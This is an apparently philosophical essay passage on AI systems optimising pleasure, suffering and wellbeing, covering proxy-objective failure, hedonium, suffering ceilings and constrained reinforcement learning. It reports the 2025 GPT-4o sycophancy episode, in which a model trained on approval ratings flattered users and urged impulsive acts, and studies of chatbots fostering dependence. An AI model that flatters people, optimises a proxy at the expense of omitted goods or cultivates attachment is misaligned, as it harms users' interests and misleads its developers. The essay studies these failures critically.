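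Yudkowsky leans towards keeping some pain, but less than we have now, and he isn't sure that this preference would last in the long run. He thinks pleasure would keep its meaning without pain to contrast it with, since different brain systems produce the two. He also points out that it is much easier to cause someone terrible pain than equally intense pleasure. One remedy would be to strengthen pleasures and remove pain that is pointless or grinds people down. Another would be to abolish pain entirely.

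### From what people want to what is good for them

Suppose the widow took the test and chose to keep her grief, even though the AI could have removed the hurt and left her attachment whole. We would know what she wants, but not whether it is good for her. On the simplest desire theory, she would be better off in one respect, because she gets what she wants. An objective list theorist would ask whether grief belongs on the list. A hedonist would say she was making a mistake, like a man who refuses a painkiller because he believes he deserves to hurt. Most of us would agree about the man, so most of us already accept that people can want suffering that does them no good.

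Researchers face the same problem when they interpret surveys. Benjamin and colleagues note that economists often assume people's choices reveal what is good for them, while psychologists often measure this by how people feel. If a student chooses a career that will make her less happy, the economists would take her choice to show what matters to her, while the psychologists might call it a mistake. When Benjamin's team pointed out this conflict to the Cornell students and asked about any such choices they might have made, only 7 per cent called them a mistake, though 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Someone who thinks that informed preferences determine what is good for people should take this result seriously, but a hedonist need not, since the students could be wrong even after reflection.

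Nearly all of this evidence concerns suffering that people choose for themselves. Wilson's participants pressed the button themselves. People who enjoy horror films know they are safe and can leave, and would not enjoy being chased in real life. Choosing an experience can change how it feels, and lets people stop when they have had enough. The same pain may feel worse and do a person less good if someone else imposes it.

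An AI therefore couldn't justify making anyone suffer by citing surveys in which the average person's ideal is 75 on a scale from pure sadness to pure happiness. Some of those people chose 100. The rest didn't say which sadness they had in mind, and a woman who would keep her grief for her husband may not want a toothache.

Her grief is also harder to classify than the pain of a marathon. She didn't choose it, because she didn't choose her husband's death. But if the AI offers to take the grief away and she refuses, she has chosen to keep it, and she can change her mind later. Her refusal gives the AI a reason to leave her grief alone, but not a reason to let her husband die so that she could miss him.

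## What happens when pleasure or satisfaction is optimised hard

An AI gives up very little by leaving one widow's grief alone. But an AI that ran a whole society to maximise pleasure would decide how to use everyone's time, land and money, which people need for friendship, knowledge and achievement as well as pleasure.

### How leaving a good out can destroy it

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. A person cares about several features of the world and always wants more of each. The features draw on the same limited resources, so once these run out, getting more of one feature means having less of another. The person gives a robot a score to maximise, called a proxy, that counts only some of the features. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until it can't raise the score any further.

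If the robot reaches a final state, everything missing from the score will be at its lowest possible level. Suppose the score counts pleasure but not friendship, and some friendship remains at the end. The robot could remove a little of it and use the freed resources to produce more pleasure. That would raise the score, so the robot had not reached a final state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they score it only on revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Two goods are enough to see why: pleasure minus pain (p) and non-hedonic goods (k), now for a whole society. As in the original example, the squares of the goods can't add up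 to more than 100:

value = p + k, where p² + k² ≤ 100

An AI that maximises p alone would take the society through these stages:

| Stage | p | k | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Still improving | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Best possible | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| Past the best | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Back to the starting value | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The AI's early changes are good, because these people have plenty of friendship and knowledge but not much pleasure. Designers who checked on it halfway would conclude that it was working well. The last change adds 0.4 units of pleasure and removes 2.8 units of everything else. The AI still makes it, because those losses don't affect its score.

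The loss can be much larger if k can fall below zero, for example because people can have enemies and false beliefs, not just lack friends and knowledge. Suppose lowering k to one unit below zero adds another 0.1 to pleasure, and each further unit adds half as much as the one before. Pleasure stays below 10.2, but the AI keeps lowering k, and when k reaches −20 the value is about −9.8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the value can end up below any given level if at least one omitted good can fall far enough.

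Their proof also needs a condition on how the goods trade off. Roughly, increasing or decreasing any good far enough must eventually make the world impossible or bad. This tends to hold when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, or requires giving up more of the other goods. It fails if gaining a unit of pleasure always means losing exactly one equally valuable unit of other goods, because the AI could then replace all the friendship in the world with pleasure without changing the total value.

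The assumption that the goods compete is easier to doubt, at least while friendship remains a good way to produce pleasure. They start to compete once the AI can produce the same pleasure with fewer resources by leaving out friends, so the model describes a very capable AI better than a weak one. NeurIPS's summary of its reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also notes concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

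One remedy is to make the AI leave everything outside its score unchanged, so that any rise in the score is a real improvement. But the society in the table has no spare resources, so an AI that had to hold k at 9.6 could not raise p at all. Designers would also have to identify everything that must stay the same, which may be nearly as hard as including it all in the score.

The designers could instead keep changing the score. At the start of the table, a small amount of resources does more than three times as much good if it goes to pleasure, so p is the right target. By the time p and k are both 7.07, the designers should have stopped the AI or changed what it maximises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of supervision produces steady improvement, as long as the AI works slowly enough for people to react and never destroys one good without gaining some of another. Without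 that second assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the AI off at once.

The supervisors also have to keep caring about k, and they may stop if the AI raises p partly by making people content to live without friends.

### Why a hedonist loses nothing

A hedonist can accept every step of the proof and still be pleased with the outcome. For her, p is all that is good for people, so it isn't a proxy. By her measure, the society in the table improves from 2.8 to 10, and the AI was right to make the last change. The result therefore can't be used as an argument against hedonism, because applying it assumes that the omitted goods matter.

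Hedonists should still worry about hard optimisation, because no designer can score an AI on pleasure itself. A score based on what people report, for example, leaves out the suffering of babies and animals. If causing that suffering is sometimes the easiest way to raise the reports, then under the model the AI will cause as much suffering of that kind as it can. A hedonist and a pluralist would both say that the AI had gone wrong.

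### Hedonium

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a genie that can rebuild almost anything. It gives you fifty years to choose a moral theory, which it will then enforce exactly throughout the universe. If you choose hedonistic utilitarianism, it turns all available resources into copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience it can have. People who discuss such futures call matter arranged in this way hedonium.

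Other definitions of the goal lead to other strange results. If designers define pleasure as the gloss that human brains add to sensations, an AI might alter everyone's brain so that lying still on the ground feels as good as anything can. If they define it as any reward signal, the AI could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's reward signal to its maximum, whether or not these minds feel anything.

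Satisfying desires instead would not obviously be safer. People want things that conflict with what others want, and often with other things they want themselves. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the easiest way to satisfy everyone may be to rewire them to want only to lie on the ground.

Many people who hope for a very happy future picture something more familiar, in which huge numbers of people have friends and memories. An AI that maximised pleasure would create this future only if no other use of its resources produced more pleasure. Suppose that running a solitary mind takes 1 unit of computing power, and that keeping track of each acquaintance adds 0.01. In a community where everyone knows 100 others, each mind takes 2 units. The same computers could run twice as many solitary minds, so company would be worth including only if it at least doubled everyone's pleasure. Similarly, the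 AI would include a runner's years of training only if they produced at least as much pleasure as using the same computing power to repeat the moment when she wins.

Perhaps nothing can feel pleasure without memories, plans and a sense of time passing. The most efficient way to produce pleasure might then be to create something like ordinary lives. But a hedonist who relies on this to make her view acceptable seems to admit that pleasure without such a life would not be worth producing, and therefore that something besides pleasure matters.

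A hedonist could say that hedonium would be wonderful. We may recoil from it because we imagine being bored or lonely, but the minds in it would be neither. Each would feel at least as good as any of us ever has, and none would lack anything it wanted. Muehlhauser and Helm think our dislike of such worlds suggests that pleasure isn't the only thing we value. They are probably right, but we may value things that don't make us better off.

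A hedonist can also oppose hedonium without giving up hedonism. If an AI used the widow's body as raw material, she would lose all her future pleasure, which would be very bad for her on any theory. The new minds' pleasure would not compensate her, so only a hedonist who also accepts a duty to maximise total pleasure would recommend the exchange.

Bramble could object on other grounds, since he thinks that repeating the same pleasure does not in itself benefit a mind. But the AI could avoid this objection by making minds that last only a moment, each enjoying its pleasure for the first time. The more basic defence is to reject the duty to maximise. This succeeds as a defence of hedonism about wellbeing, but would not protect anyone from an AI whose designers had already told it to maximise the total.

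### How small a target each theory leaves

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) examines how easily humanity could miss out on most of the future's potential value. It calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one we could feasibly achieve. A moral view is "fussy" if it implies that, even if we survived, we would be very unlikely to reach a mostly great future without seriously trying to.

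Their examples include a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective list theory, this future might lose almost everything of value. But if only experience matters, a future of people with close friends and great achievements could be a tremendous waste, because the same resources could have supported happiness machines.

Hedonism might seem to make a good future easier to reach, since only one thing has to go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, the best in a thousand scores about 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures score at least half as much as the best in a thousand. If pleasure were the only factor, about half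 of futures would score at least half as much as the best in a thousand under that model.

But the hedonist's target may be small for a different reason, which is that some uses of resources may produce far more pleasure than others. If the best use produces 1,000 times as much pleasure as ordinary happy lives, a galaxy full of happy people achieves only 0.1 per cent of what it could have. Moorhouse and MacAskill think something like this is likely for most kinds of value. The most efficient arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

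The size of the target therefore depends less on the theory of wellbeing than on whether more resources always add value. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. This is true whether its people have pleasure alone or a mixture of goods. If value has a low upper limit, a hedonist or a pluralist might be satisfied with much less. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views of this kind are fussy too, because even a tiny proportion of suffering can then spoil an otherwise excellent future.

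They admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that we should prefer a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of human extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful, such as one where a hundred billion happy people are free to live almost as they like. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has a reason to think that the range of near-best futures is wider, and that a merely good future would not be such a failure.

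### What happens when developers optimise for approval

Unlike the genie in Muehlhauser and Helm's story, which has no common sense, today's chatbots usually understand what people mean by vague instructions. But developers still train them on numerical scores, and training can push a chatbot towards whatever raises the score, even if the chatbot could explain why this is a bad idea.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

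OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update because its automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

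This resembles the early part of the table, where designers who look only at the score think nothing is wrong. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings measured approval, but not honesty or the user's longer-term interests. OpenAI's account was its own early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The company corrected the mistake within days because its staff still cared about what the ratings had missed.

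### Engagement, loneliness and attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of longer-term effects by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

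People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their starting levels. This looks like the competition for time in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra chatting. Across all groups, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

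People with the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those using text. But among people who spent the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were less dependent and slightly less lonely than those using text. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of harm as well as benefit.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's friendliness more precisely. They found a pattern in Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity that made it joke, share feelings and show an interest in the user. They strengthened or reversed this pattern to make five versions, from very cold to very warm. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 others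 each had only one conversation.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also became sadder about ending their conversations, somewhat more so with the warmer versions. Most of that increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also felt less understood as the month went on. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that wanting was becoming separate from liking, as it did in Berridge's rats. An AI that aimed at attachment could therefore fail by a hedonist's standards too.

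The warmer versions were no more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. That is disappointing, but it doesn't show that a good left out of the score was destroyed. People also liked the moderately warm versions best, so a developer who aimed only at engagement would stop well short of the warmest one. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the score always rises with more of what it counts.

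These studies are good evidence that people can approve of and engage with systems that are not good for them. They are much weaker evidence about pleasure itself. To show that maximising pleasure crowds out other goods, researchers would need to find a system that made people feel better month after month while their friendships or understanding declined. Neither trial found this. The heavy users in Fang and colleagues' trial saw less of other people, but they were also lonelier, so a hedonist could object to this outcome just as strongly as a pluralist.

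### What developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update, so stating an aim was not enough to ensure that training served it. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people, which discourages its models from fostering isolation or emotional reliance. Under the Model Spec, models should also respect users' freedom to make up their own minds.

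Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to what the user wants now, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Claude may let people rely on it if they would endorse this on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Claude can give emotional support to people who seek it while caring about whether they have other sources of support. The constitution also warns against paternalism and asks Claude to respect choices that are the user's to make.

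Neither company makes maximising total pleasure or wellbeing a goal, and both treat engagement for its own sake as a danger. The constitution relies more on what a user would endorse on reflection. This works well for someone who wants some code, but less well if months of conversation have changed what the user would endorse.

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues from institutions including Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic argue that developers should do more than prevent harm, just as doctors promote health as well as treat disease. An AI could satisfy every safety rule and still flatter people, or give them quick answers when they wanted to understand something. Training on people's preferences can make this worse, because people often prefer flattery to truth.

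They propose a pluralist view, describing theories based on pleasure, desire, objective goods and the excellent use of human capacities without choosing between them. They suggest that developing virtues can help us achieve meaningful goals, and that achieving these goals can bring satisfaction and happiness. This is plausible for much of ordinary life, but the omitted-goods result concerns cases where more of one good means less of another. A designer then needs some way to decide how much of each to keep.

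Laukkonen and colleagues would leave much of that decision to users and their communities. They distinguish between guiding people towards goals they have chosen and imposing goals on them, and they warn that an AI which treats wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise could become paternalistic. Some people could choose a system that simply follows instructions, and others could choose one that holds them to their long-term aims. A hedonist could presumably ask for one that made her life as pleasant as possible. But these choices are real only if the AI people talk to every night hasn't already shaped what they want.

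## How a limit on suffering would work

Developers can let people choose what their AI aims at and still limit what it may do in pursuit of those aims. A suffering ceiling is one such limit, and works like the rule against breaking vases. The AI chooses the plan with the highest expected value among those whose expected suffering is at or below the ceiling:

maximise E[V(x)] subject to E[S(x)] ≤ c

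Here V(x) is the value of a plan x under the designers' chosen theory of wellbeing, S(x) is the suffering it involves, and c is the ceiling. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

### Four plans

Suppose an AI must choose between four plans for a society and can predict how much pleasure (P), suffering (S) and non-hedonic goods (G) each would produce.

| Plan | P | S | G | P − S | P − S + G |
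|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 80 | 5 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| C | 70 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 140 | 0 | 140 |

A hedonist AI that maximises P − S chooses A, where everyone feels wonderful but has no friends. A pluralist AI that maximises P − S + G chooses D, where people achieve a great deal but suffer as much as they enjoy themselves.

If the designers give the pluralist AI a ceiling of 20, it chooses C. With a ceiling of 5 it chooses B, and with a ceiling of zero it chooses A. So a zero ceiling makes it choose as the hedonist AI does, even though it still counts friendship and knowledge as good. Designers who insisted that nobody should ever suffer could bring about hedonic collapse without being hedonists.

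This happens because every plan with non-hedonic goods also involves some suffering. Given a fifth plan with P = 90, S = 0 and G = 40, the pluralist AI would score it 130 and choose it under a zero ceiling. Jo Cameron's life suggests that people can have many of these goods with very little suffering, but probably can't have all of them without any suffering.

A ceiling on suffering doesn't change the hedonist AI's choice, since A involves no suffering. The designers need a floor on other goods to change it. If G must be at least 50, the AI chooses B, which has the highest P − S of the three plans left. Designers can combine the two limits, but a ceiling of 5 and a floor of 80 would rule out all four plans. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) assumes that at least one option satisfies every limit. Designers can't count on that, so they should decide in advance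 which limit to relax.

### Ceilings compared with weights

Designers could instead leave every plan available and make suffering count for more. Let k be the weight on suffering, so that the AI maximises P − kS + G:

| Weight on suffering | Plan chosen |
|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | D |
| From 1.25 to about 1.33 | C |
| From about 1.33 to 6 | B |
| Above 6 | A |

The designers would have to set the weight almost exactly right to get C, but any ceiling from 20 to just under 60 would produce it.

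A large enough benefit can also outweigh suffering, whatever weight suffering is given, as it did with the penalty for broken vases. With k = 10 the AI chooses A, but if D's other goods rose from 140 to 1,140, D would score 600 and the AI would choose it, despite the same 60 units of suffering. A ceiling of 20 would still exclude D. It would also exclude a plan that cured every disease but involved 21 units of suffering, so designers who are unsure where to put the ceiling may prefer a weight. They can also use both, as the pluralist AI does when it subtracts S from the score of a plan whose S is below the ceiling.

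A ceiling can lead the AI to choose a plan that it would not choose under any weight alone. Suppose C had 78 units of other goods instead of 80. Without a ceiling, the AI would choose D for weights below about 1.27 and B for weights from there up to 6. With a ceiling of 20 and a weight of 1, it would still choose C, which scores 128.

But it could do better by choosing at random. If it picked D with a probability of about 27 per cent and B otherwise, expected suffering would be exactly 20 and expected value about 129. The rule allows this because it limits only expected suffering. People would then have more than a one in four chance of suffering three times the ceiling.

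### What the ceiling applies to

Designers could prevent such gambles by limiting the probability of severe suffering as well as the expected amount. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes both from a limit that must hold in every state the system reaches. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about robots, explains how to get a limit on probability from a limit on a running total. Suppose we want a patient to have at most a 3 per cent chance of any day of agony in the next 30. We add 0.999 to the total for each day of agony, subtract 0.001 for every other day, and require the expected total to be zero or less. The expected number of days of agony is then at most 0.03, so the chance of even one is at most 3 per cent. This works exactly if later days count as much as earlier ones.

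The designers also have to decide whether to limit total suffering, average suffering or each person's suffering. A limit on the total gets stricter as the population grows, so an AI could comply by ensuring that fewer people are born. A limit on the average could allow a few people to suffer extremely. If one person in a million suffers 20,000 units and nobody else suffers, the average is only 0.02 units. A separate limit for each person avoids both problems, but it would allow a million people to suffer just below the limit.

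Within one life, the designers could limit average suffering or the worst moment. Eighty years is about 700,000 hours, so an hour of torture at an intensity of 700 would raise the hourly average by only 0.001. A limit on the worst moment would rule out the torture but permit decades of dull misery. I think a sensible rule would need both limits.

The effect of the limit also depends on whether it covers suffering that the AI merely allows. A limit only on suffering the AI causes would permit it to watch a child drown, while a limit on all suffering it could prevent would require it to interfere almost everywhere, even with a widow's grief.

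In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a room. Many readers feel they would reject those terms. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, suggests that this is because the citizens are using the child. When he imagines instead that she lives in a distant country and that the city does not benefit from her suffering but would be destroyed by rescuing her, he no longer has the same reaction. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld still has it, at least about an earlier version of the story by William James.

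If Mogensen is right, designers should set a strict ceiling on the suffering the AI causes, and weigh the suffering it allows against other things. But the distinction between causing and allowing is hard to apply to an AI that controls a whole society's medicine. If it gives a painkiller to one hospital instead of another, the second hospital's patients could reasonably say it caused their pain.

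### Whose tolerance counts

A woman training for a marathon accepts sore legs to finish. An AI may not make her neighbour's legs sore to help her finish, even if the neighbour also runs marathons and would accept the same pain for her own race.

One reason is that the runner benefits from her own pain. The totals for D are the same whether 60 volunteers each suffer one unit for their own projects or one person suffers all 60 units for everyone else's. Many of us would accept the first arrangement but not the second. The runner can also stop when she has had enough. Even if the AI gave the neighbour plenty of pleasure in return, she would not have agreed to the exchange.

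In an introduction to suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding give particular weight to this lack of agreement. They distinguish victims who reject their suffering from victims who can't judge it, such as animals or people in too much distress to think, and they regard severe suffering as a serious moral problem in both cases. They also describe a 1979 principle from the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson, that we may never benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if doing so means that someone else dies, suffers unbearably or is degraded.

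We often impose suffering on people who haven't agreed to it. Parents take babies for injections, and governments build roads where some people will be badly hurt. But the baby benefits from the injection, and most people at risk from the roads also use them and can vote on them. We don't justify the pain in either case by pointing out that somebody else would put up with it.

I think the best rule is to give each person a strict default ceiling on suffering, which she can raise for herself and lower again whenever she likes. The widow could then keep her grief without requiring anyone else to keep theirs. As with the widow's consent, the AI should gain nothing when people raise their ceilings. Babies and animals can't raise theirs, so an AI should exceed the default for them only to spare them something worse or to benefit them clearly.

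### The case for giving suffering priority

Some philosophers would object that this still weighs suffering against other goods. Suffering-focused views give priority to reducing suffering, especially when it is severe. The strictest version is negative utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. Karl Popper, who inspired the label without using it, wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure".

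Knutsson and Vinding argue that relieving suffering is urgent in a way that creating extra pleasure is not. Starving people need help now, but it is not an emergency that a contented person could be ecstatic, and failing to create extra pleasure leaves no victim. A hedonist can reply that starvation is much worse than ordinary pleasures are good, so adding up pleasure and pain would also put starvation first. We would need to compare the worst pain with an equally intense pleasure to tell these explanations apart, and hardly anyone has felt such a pleasure.

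Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe futures in which severe suffering vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Classical utilitarians, who give pleasure and pain equal weight, would want to avoid such a future, but they might accept it if an even larger number of happy lives could not be created without it. If the hedonist's sum were the only safeguard, it might therefore permit suffering on this scale.

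Many people who reject strict negative utilitarianism believe that some suffering is too terrible for any amount of happiness to make up for. Philosophers call this a lexical threshold. Mogensen derives one from two claims about lives. One is that some number of lives full of torture would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The other is that enough lives that are only just not worth living can outweigh any number of good ones. His argument runs as follows:

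1. Suppose a single tortured life were no worse than some number of lives that are only just not worth living, say a million.
2. Then ten tortured lives would be no worse than ten million such lives, and so on for any number of tortured lives.
3. But the first claim is that enough tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. So even one tortured life must be worse than any number of them.
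4. Enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of good ones.
5. Therefore one tortured life outweighs any number of good ones.

The argument also assumes that we can always rank two populations, that the rankings are consistent, and that they don't depend on unaffected people. Mogensen does not claim that we should accept the conclusion. A hedonist who adds up pleasure and pain will reject the first claim, but must then say that ten billion people in lifelong agony would be better than a large enough number of people with slightly disappointing lives. I find that about as hard to accept as the threshold.

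Bob Fischer of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tests objective list theories with an example similar to Pummer's example of a lopsided life. Tortured Tim has friendship, love, knowledge and useful skills but is in extraordinarily intense pain. Fischer thinks these goods can't make Tim well off overall. If they could, it would make sense for Tim to choose an extra day of torture over dying a day sooner.

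This limits how much non-hedonic goods can be worth. Suppose pleasure and pain alone can take a person from −100 to 100, and Tim is at −100. If he is still below zero when his other goods are counted, those goods are worth less than 100, and adding them to the best possible pleasure would widen the range by less than half. If torture has taken away half of his other goods, the full set could be worth up to 200, which would double the range. If there are also equally large non-hedonic bads, such as being violated, the range could triple. Fischer allows for a factor of ten to be cautious, because he wants to know how much the choice of theory could affect comparisons between humans and other animals.

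One reader objected that Fischer had compared extreme pain with ordinary goods. This reader imagined Tim getting frostbite on an expedition to the North Pole with his oldest friends, after years of training. This makes his goods greater, but Tim would surely still want his frostbite treated. Another reader pointed out that many people would choose a moderately pleasant real life over a lifetime of bliss in an experience machine, which suggests that non-hedonic goods can outweigh even the greatest pleasures. Both judgements can be right if torture lowers wellbeing further below zero than bliss raises it above zero. A pluralist can keep her list of goods and still reject D if it includes someone like Tim.

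The usual objection to thresholds is the hypersensitivity Pummer described, in which a tiny difference in pain completely changes the verdict. *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, a forum post, gives the example of someone scalded by boiling water that is made slightly cooler each time, until it is only a nuisance. Knutsson replies that the value of happiness might grow more and more slowly as there is more of it, much like the cap on non-hedonic goods. If that value never passed 1,000, no amount of happiness could make up for pain of 1,001, while a vast amount could make up for pain of 999. The two pains would still be almost equally bad. This answers the objection when we compare pain with happiness, but not when we compare one great pain with many small ones.

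Designers can set a ceiling for an AI without solving this problem. A speed limit of 50 doesn't imply that driving at 51 is far worse than driving at 50, and a ceiling chosen as a safety rule doesn't imply that the value of a life changes sharply at that point. But designers have to avoid treating any chance of torture, however small, as worse than everything else put together. Almost every plan carries some such chance, so the AI could hardly ever act.

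### Would it be best to end all life?

Suppose another plan, E, painlessly kills everyone, so P, S and G are all zero. An AI that only minimised suffering would be indifferent between A and E. If A involved even one mild headache, the AI would choose E. Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection in Swedish in 1955 against a view of his own, and R. N. Smart raised it against negative utilitarianism in 1958.

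The objection applies to some ceilings too. If A involved one headache, a zero ceiling would rule out A as well as B, C and D, so even the pluralist AI would have to choose E. A higher ceiling on total suffering has the same result if people already suffer more than it allows and the AI can't help them fast enough. Designers can avoid this by applying the ceiling only to suffering the AI causes, or by adding a separate constraint against killing.

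Defenders of suffering-focused views have several replies. Knutsson and Vinding point out that such views can include rights, and that someone may think being killed is bad for a person even if it doesn't hurt. Mogensen adds that a lexical threshold is a claim about which outcomes are better, so it doesn't by itself imply that anyone should bring them about. We could also set the threshold at suffering so terrible that it may never occur. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) bases negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

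David Pearce argues that nobody could plan to end all life without causing a great deal of distress. This may be true of humans, but an AI might be able to end all life instantly and without warning, so we should not rely on his argument.

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that traditional utilitarians have the same problem. Suppose the world has become a paradise without any suffering, and someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings who would be slightly happier in total. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, and a hedonist AI that maximised P − S would do it for a single extra unit of pleasure. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, also accepts that many of the common objections to it apply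 equally to classical utilitarianism.

Knutsson has a good reply to anyone who wants the AI to maximise a total. But the reply doesn't make killing everyone more acceptable, and it gives a pluralist another reason to include a separate ban on killing, whatever the AI maximises.

### Measuring suffering

Applying any of these rules requires a number for S. Knutsson quotes two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They nearly agreed about caged hens, rating them −8 and −7, but they rated chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. The same chicken farm could therefore be well below a ceiling on S using the first expert's rating and far above it using the second's.

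Designers can allow for some of this uncertainty by leaving a margin. If the AI estimates C's suffering at 20 but could be wrong by 3 in either direction, it should treat C's suffering as 23 and choose B under a ceiling of 20. A margin does not help if the people who label the training data all make the same mistake, such as ignoring animals. More data would then make the AI more confident in the wrong number.

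### Can current training methods enforce a ceiling?

Engineers already train systems to maximise one score while keeping another below a limit. The usual method enforces the limit with a weight that changes during training. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for language models, the method gives harm more weight in the next update when expected harm exceeds the limit.

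In the original example, a pluralist AI with a ceiling of 20 would start with a weight of 1 and choose D. Because D's suffering of 60 exceeds the ceiling, the method would raise the weight to 1.1, then 1.2, then 1.3, when the AI would choose C and the weight would stop changing. If C had only 78 units of other goods, no weight would select it, and the AI could end up switching between B and D. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the limit and the adjustable weight as equivalent, but for agents that may choose at random. The standard method can therefore produce the same gamble that made a limit on expected suffering look inadequate.

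*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) says that many researchers limit expected harm because this is feasible, and describes it as a relaxed version of limiting the model's outputs themselves. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the common methods leave rare, severe harm uncontrolled. Some alternatives instead limit the average harm across the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent. One of these assumes that harm follows a bell curve, so it can fail when extreme harm is more common than that.

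In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rank each model's answers from least to most harmful and compare a new model with an older one at each rank. Ideally, the new model's answer would be no more harmful at any rank. In training, however, they add up the improvements and ignore the ranks at which the new model is worse. A model could therefore pass by making most answers a little safer while its worst answers became more harmful. Giving more weight to the worst answers, as they also propose, should make this less likely. In their experiments, the method produced less harmful answers than the standard one and was about as helpful.

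A model may also meet the limit in training only by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a model under a stricter limit than the one they want, then test it on held-back examples. They release it only if they can be confident, to a level chosen in advance, that its average harm is within the limit. In 30 trials where they allowed a 10 per cent chance of failure, the method never failed. In a single comparison at five increasingly strict limits, their method met all five, while the standard method missed the two strictest.

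These methods could enforce a limit on suffering if we could score suffering reliably. The scores in these experiments came from a model trained on people's judgements of which of two answers was more harmful, so the guarantee covers only harm as that model scores it. The guarantee also assumes that people will keep asking the kinds of questions they asked during training. An AI that ran a society would make that assumption less reliable, because it would change how people lived and what they asked for.

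When the 2025 method can't find a model that passes, it returns "No Solution Found". Its designers consider this safe, because a developer can go back to an earlier model. A hospital AI that found no acceptable plan could not assume that doing nothing was safe, since its patients might already be in pain.

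## Which mistake would cost more

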